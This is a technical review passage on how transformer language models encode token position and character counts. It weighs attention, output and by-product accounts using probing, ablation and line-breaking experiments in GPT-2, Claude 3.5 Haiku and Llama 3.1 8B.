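The direct evidence that attention reads a helix for ordinary token position comes from one small model with a learned table of position embeddings. Evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku strengthens the case for position-like quantities in general, and in that model the use of the code depends on the curve's shape. Neither result shows that the code is linear because attention uses it, since a head can learn to read whatever regular curve is present.

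Timing could help separate the two possibilities. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, from 2026, followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The curve for the character count appeared fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing harm as the curve formed.

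If the curve had formed long before the model needed it, that would have favoured the by-product account, but this experiment found no sign of it. The experiment shows little more than that, partly because its training task directly rewards a character count, whereas almost nothing in ordinary text rewards a token count for its own sake. The subspace was also defined by a curve that hadn't formed yet early on, so removing it then could hardly have done any harm.

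Gurnee and colleagues show that packing ordered points into a few dimensions, with neighbours close and others far apart, produces a rippled curve even without attention. A generic curve of this sort has no shift map, which is a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Haiku's character code has one, at least approximately, and its heads use it. This doesn't necessarily support the attention account, because the best low-dimensional copy of a similarity that depends only on distance also has a shift map. Smoothness combined with symmetry could therefore supply the map before any head learned to use it.

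A more direct test would train models with GPT-2's design but block the queries and keys from reading the position table, while still letting the values and feed-forward layers use it. If the table still formed a helix with a fixed shift map, the use of the table in attention scores couldn't be the cause. If the table formed an irregular curve instead, the attention account would gain the causal evidence it now lacks.

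## Does position reach the model's output?

The output account depends on position affecting a model's predictions, even though training almost never requires the model to output a position. The account can explain a strong position code in the last layer only if this effect is large.

In a left-to-right model, a token's position is the number of tokens before it, so position adds no information to the full context. It can help only as a convenient summary of how much text precedes the token.

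### How far position shifts predictions

The end-of-document token is the one most obviously tied to length. *Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of document lengths in a training set, where half the documents have at most 466 words and a tenth have more than 1,441. This distribution determines how often a document that has reached a given length ends at the next word.

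| Words so far | Share of documents that reach this range | Average chance of ending at each word |
|---|---|---|
| 0–154 | 100% | 0.07% |
| 154–220 | 90% | 0.18% |
| 466–571 | 50% | 0.21% |
| 935–1,441 | 20% | 0.14% |
| 1,441–4,955 | 10% | 0.07% |

The chance of ending varies by a factor of three, so the log-odds of the end marker change by about 1.1. This has little effect on the loss because the marker is rare. If a model predicted 0.07% where the true rate was 0.21%, its loss would rise by only about 0.001 nats per word (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A model can often predict the end of a document from the text, so position contributes even less. The rate also rises and then falls, so for predicting this token alone, a hump-shaped code would be better than a straight line or a helix with several turns.

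Predictions also improve as the context grows. When Haviv and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with a learned position table, perplexity was 14.94 on passages of 256 tokens, 13.77 on 512, 13.05 on 1,024 and 12.72 on 2,048. If the loss at a given position is about the same in all four models, these averages imply the following perplexities for separate stretches of text:

| Stretch of the passage | Implied perplexity |
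|---|---|
| First 256 tokens | 14.9 |
| Next 256 | 12.7 |
| Next 512 | 12.4 |
| Last 1,024 | 12.4 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes early in the text. The average final hidden state has to change as predictions become more confident, so part of a last-layer position code may reflect only how much evidence is available. Confidence can rise without any information about the position t, because the earlier words make the next one easier to predict.

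Haviv and colleagues also divided passages of 1,024 tokens into eight equal segments and compared the NoPE model with the learned-table model in each. The NoPE model did about as well or slightly worse in every segment. An explicit position signal therefore gave no large advantage near the start, where position should be most useful because texts tend to open in typical ways. But the comparison can't measure the whole effect of position, because the NoPE model also gets position information from the causal mask.

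A cleaner test is to compare the model's predictions for the same text at different positions. Huber and colleagues filled the 131,072-token input of Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, with 64 copies of one 2,048-token block. They compared the hidden states and predictions at the last token before the end marker in each copy. The hidden states became less alike with each layer. The ten most likely next tokens stayed mostly the same, but their probabilities and order changed.

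This is weak evidence that position shifts predictions. The experiment used a single text, about breakfast cereals, and Huber and colleagues don't report an average size for the change. Their explanation, that rotary encoding carries absolute position through to the output, conflicts with their statement that the copies can't attend to one another. Without attention between copies, every rotary score depends only on distances within a copy, so moving a copy doesn't change its scores. Its hidden states and predictions should then be identical at every position, apart from rounding errors.

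The differences must therefore come from something else, such as rounding in the rotation angles or another part of the model that depends on position. If the copies could in fact attend to one another, the later ones would also have the same text earlier in their context, which could change the predictions even if position had no effect.

### Shuffling the earlier words

Haviv and colleagues tested whether their NoPE model uses position. They picked a random token in each of 100 Wikipedia passages, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the loss on that token alone. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the position information it acquires.

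A rise of 7 in the loss makes the correct token about 1,100 times less likely if the loss is in nats, or about 130 times if it is in bits. For comparison, the model's perplexity of 20.97 on the same dataset corresponds to a loss of 3.0 nats or 4.4 bits. But shuffling changes the order of the words without changing the chosen token's absolute position. The same number of tokens still comes before it, so a head that counts by averaging over a marked first token would produce the same count if the marker stayed in place.

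Much of the damage may also come from changing the last word of the context. A model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the token before it, and shuffling usually puts a different word there. A prediction for the word after "United" gets worse if the last word becomes "of", even in a model that treats the rest of the context as an unordered collection. Keeping the last few words in place and shuffling only the earlier ones would reduce this problem, though it still wouldn't test absolute position.

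The result shows that predictions depend heavily on word order. Attention can account for word order through relative distance or the similarity of nearby vectors, so position does not have to reach the output layer as a coordinate.

### The code fades in the last layers

In the same study, Haviv and colleagues used probes to show that every model, whatever its position scheme, lost a good deal of position information in its final layers. The probes were small non-linear networks, so a shift to a code that linear probes can't read would not alone explain the drop.

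Song and Zhong (2024) found a similar decline with a different method in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. For each layer, they divided the largest spread of the position part of the hidden states (the positional mean vectors) along any direction by the largest spread of the full hidden states. A ratio of 1 means that position dominates the direction in which the hidden states vary most.

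| Layer | GPT-2, web pages | GPT-2, Wikipedia | GPT-2, GitHub | BERT, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.812 | 0.877 |
| 8 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.489 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.680 | 0.386 | 0.777 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.303 | 0.658 |
| 12 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.596 |

In GPT-2, the position part nearly vanishes by the last layer. Song and Zhong left out the first token of each text, so an attention sink's unusual vector there doesn't explain the drop. For web pages, they estimate that what remains at layer 12 still spans 12 directions, though one accounts for most of it.

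The collapse may not happen in every model. BERT's position part shrinks much less, but BERT passes its last hidden state through another trained layer before the unembedding. Song and Zhong also label their measurements for BLOOM and Llama 2 from 0 to 12, but the versions they used have 24 and 32 layers, so it is unclear whether the measurements extend to the output. On web pages, the relative size for BLOOM rises from 0.264 at label 8 to 0.589 at label 12, while for Llama 2 it barely changes and is 0.148 at label 12.

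The fading of positional information in GPT-2 fits both the output account and the attention account. On the output account, position hardly affects predictions, so the vector passed to the unembedding should contain little of it. The attention account also predicts fading, because no head remains to use the code after the last attention layer. Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because it connects directly to the loss, and this explanation is compatible with either account.

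The timing of the decline is weak evidence for the attention account. On ordinary prose, the decline in GPT-2 starts after layer 8, with several attention layers remaining. The heads whose position-only scores favour the current token are most common in the early layers, so the code fades as fewer heads seem to depend on it. The output account's theorems don't predict when the decline begins. A firmer test would find the last head in each model that depends on position and check whether the code fades soon after it.

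The fading fits the by-product account less well, since a code that nothing uses has no obvious reason to disappear. However, the position part could keep its absolute size and still become relatively small because the rest of the hidden state grows. With random tokens as input, GPT-2's final hidden states are about ten times as long as those after layer 1. Haviv and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because a good probe can ignore growth in directions unrelated to position. Their models may overwrite the code, or other information may interfere with it.

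### What does the unembedding read?

The position part's effect on the output depends on how much the position subspace overlaps with the unembedding's token vectors, so its size is only an indirect guide. Even a large component has no effect if it is at right angles to all the token vectors, and a small one can matter if it lies along a direction that separates common tokens. Neither Haviv and colleagues nor Song and Zhong measure this overlap, but it is simple to calculate for any model with public weights.

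Take k perpendicular unit directions that span the position subspace in a hidden state with d dimensions, and make them the columns of a matrix V. Let ū be the average of the token vectors u_v. Subtracting ū removes the part of the logits that is common to all tokens and cancels in the softmax. The overlap can then be defined as

overlap = [Σ_v |Vᵀ(u_v − ū)|² / k] / [Σ_v |u_v − ū|² / d]

The numerator measures how strongly the unembedding reads position directions on average, and the denominator is the same average over all directions. Random directions would give a value of 1 on average. A value near 0 would mean that the model stores position in directions the unembedding barely reads.

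This version counts rare tokens as much as common ones, so it doesn't give the effect on actual predictions. For that, let δ be the difference between the positional mean vectors at two positions in the final hidden state. Adding δ to a hidden state changes the logit of token v by u_v·δ. For small changes, the divergence between the old and new predictions is

KL ≈ ½ · Var(u_v·δ)

where the variance weights each token by its predicted probability. The result is in nats, so one can compare it directly with differences in loss. If δ adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same. Removing the position part of the final hidden state and measuring the change in loss would be a useful check, because a shift in predictions can make them better or worse.

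The accounts differ most on the middle layers, where GPT-2's position code is strong. A low overlap between the code and the unembedding there would suggest that training keeps the code out of the directions the unembedding uses, as expected if only attention uses position. A high overlap would support loosely extending the output account to earlier layers. The by-product account predicts neither. The test is limited because later layers can move position into other directions or remove it before it reaches the output.

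The final layer normalisation complicates the calculation, because position could also change every logit by rescaling the whole vector. δ should therefore be measured after normalisation, with the trained scale included in the token vectors.

### When a count decides the next token

In line breaking, a position-like number matters to the model's output. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. With a space, the word "tin" brings the total to 46, but "aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model should break the line before "aluminum". The model outputs a word or a line break, not the count itself. The count affects that choice through a comparison with the line width and the length of the next word.

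Gurnee and colleagues traced this comparison through Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The early count is approximate. After layer 1, probes that sort hidden states into 150 possible counts are typically off by 5 characters. This error may be one reason the model's line breaks aren't perfect even when the R² for the count is high.

The heads that compare the count with the line width align the two curves at an offset. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the same line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one such head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine between a count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. Several heads with different offsets together produce the number of characters left on the line.

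The number of characters left in the line takes fewer dimensions to represent than the character count, which takes six. When fewer than 40 characters are left, two directions capture 92% of the variance. Removing those two directions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Swapping in the average vector for a different number of characters left, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for the character count, changed the probability of a line break in the "aluminum" example.

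About 90% of the way through the model, the characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both curves are only moderately bent over the range from 1 to 15 characters. In an idealised version, they are straight lines along perpendicular unit vectors a and b. With i characters left and a next word of j characters, the relevant part of the hidden state is

h = i·a + j·b

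and therefore

(a − b)·h = i − j

The word fits if this number is zero or more, so a single linear map can determine this, although attention heads had to compare two curves to compute i.

Gurnee and colleagues took the plane that separates the two outcomes in the average vectors and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it would rank a random line break above a random place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicts a different next word from the one that actually follows, which is the word the test uses. The test shows that the decision can be read linearly, which is weaker evidence than the interventions on the number of characters left.

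The late arrangement is close to what the output account would predict, because a comparison that changes log-odds appears as a linear direction near the output. But the range is also short, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest is why it needs less curvature. A short arc is nearly straight regardless of how the model uses it. The original character count never has to become linear, since the output depends only on whether the next word fits.

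Haiku also seems to rely on the length of its most likely next word, rather than making this comparison for every word in its vocabulary. A general mechanism would take probability from every word too long to fit and give it to the line break, leaving the other words in the same proportions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks, and the distributions were quite different.

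They also disrupted the line-break prediction by changing the input. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of 180 two-character insertions had only moderate effects, and the more disruptive ones tended to draw away more of the heads' attention. This links the heads' counting to the final prediction without editing hidden states.

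### Improving the helix and improving the output

Todd, Haklay and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026). A linear probe for the number of characters since the last line break was most accurate at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. Three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Two coordinates rotated with the count, while the third increased almost steadily.

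An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation in the readings from individual tokens, again for counts from 20 to 150. This is lower than the 96.8% partly because individual tokens scatter around the averages. Removing the three directions at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. The model's line breaking therefore depends on these three directions, though the experiment doesn't show that it depends on the helical shape.

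Todd and colleagues then trained two versions of a small addition to the model's weights. They trained one on the correct line breaks and the other only to make the layer-5 vectors match an ideal helix, with no reward for its output. They trained both on widths up to 150 and tested them on widths up to 300.

| Model | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average line-breaking error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
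| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the output cut the error by about two thirds but barely changed the helix, so the predictions can evidently improve without the helix becoming more regular. Training on the helix also helped, which suggests the shape is at least compatible with how the later layers use the count.

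Todd and colleagues compared circular targets with a straight line in a separate task, adding a number of months to a starting month. The original model was right 36.3% of the time. Training it to place each of the two quantities at even steps along a line raised this to 60.5%, and training it to place them on circles of several periods raised it to 73.3%. The circles seem to suit the model's arithmetic better, but they used 14 dimensions in total and the lines used only two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

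The better helix alone also does not explain the better line breaks. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying activity in other low-dimensional subspaces or from later layers recovered much of the gain from helix training. Changes that training towards a cleaner helix made to other parts of the computation therefore accounted for most of the improvement.
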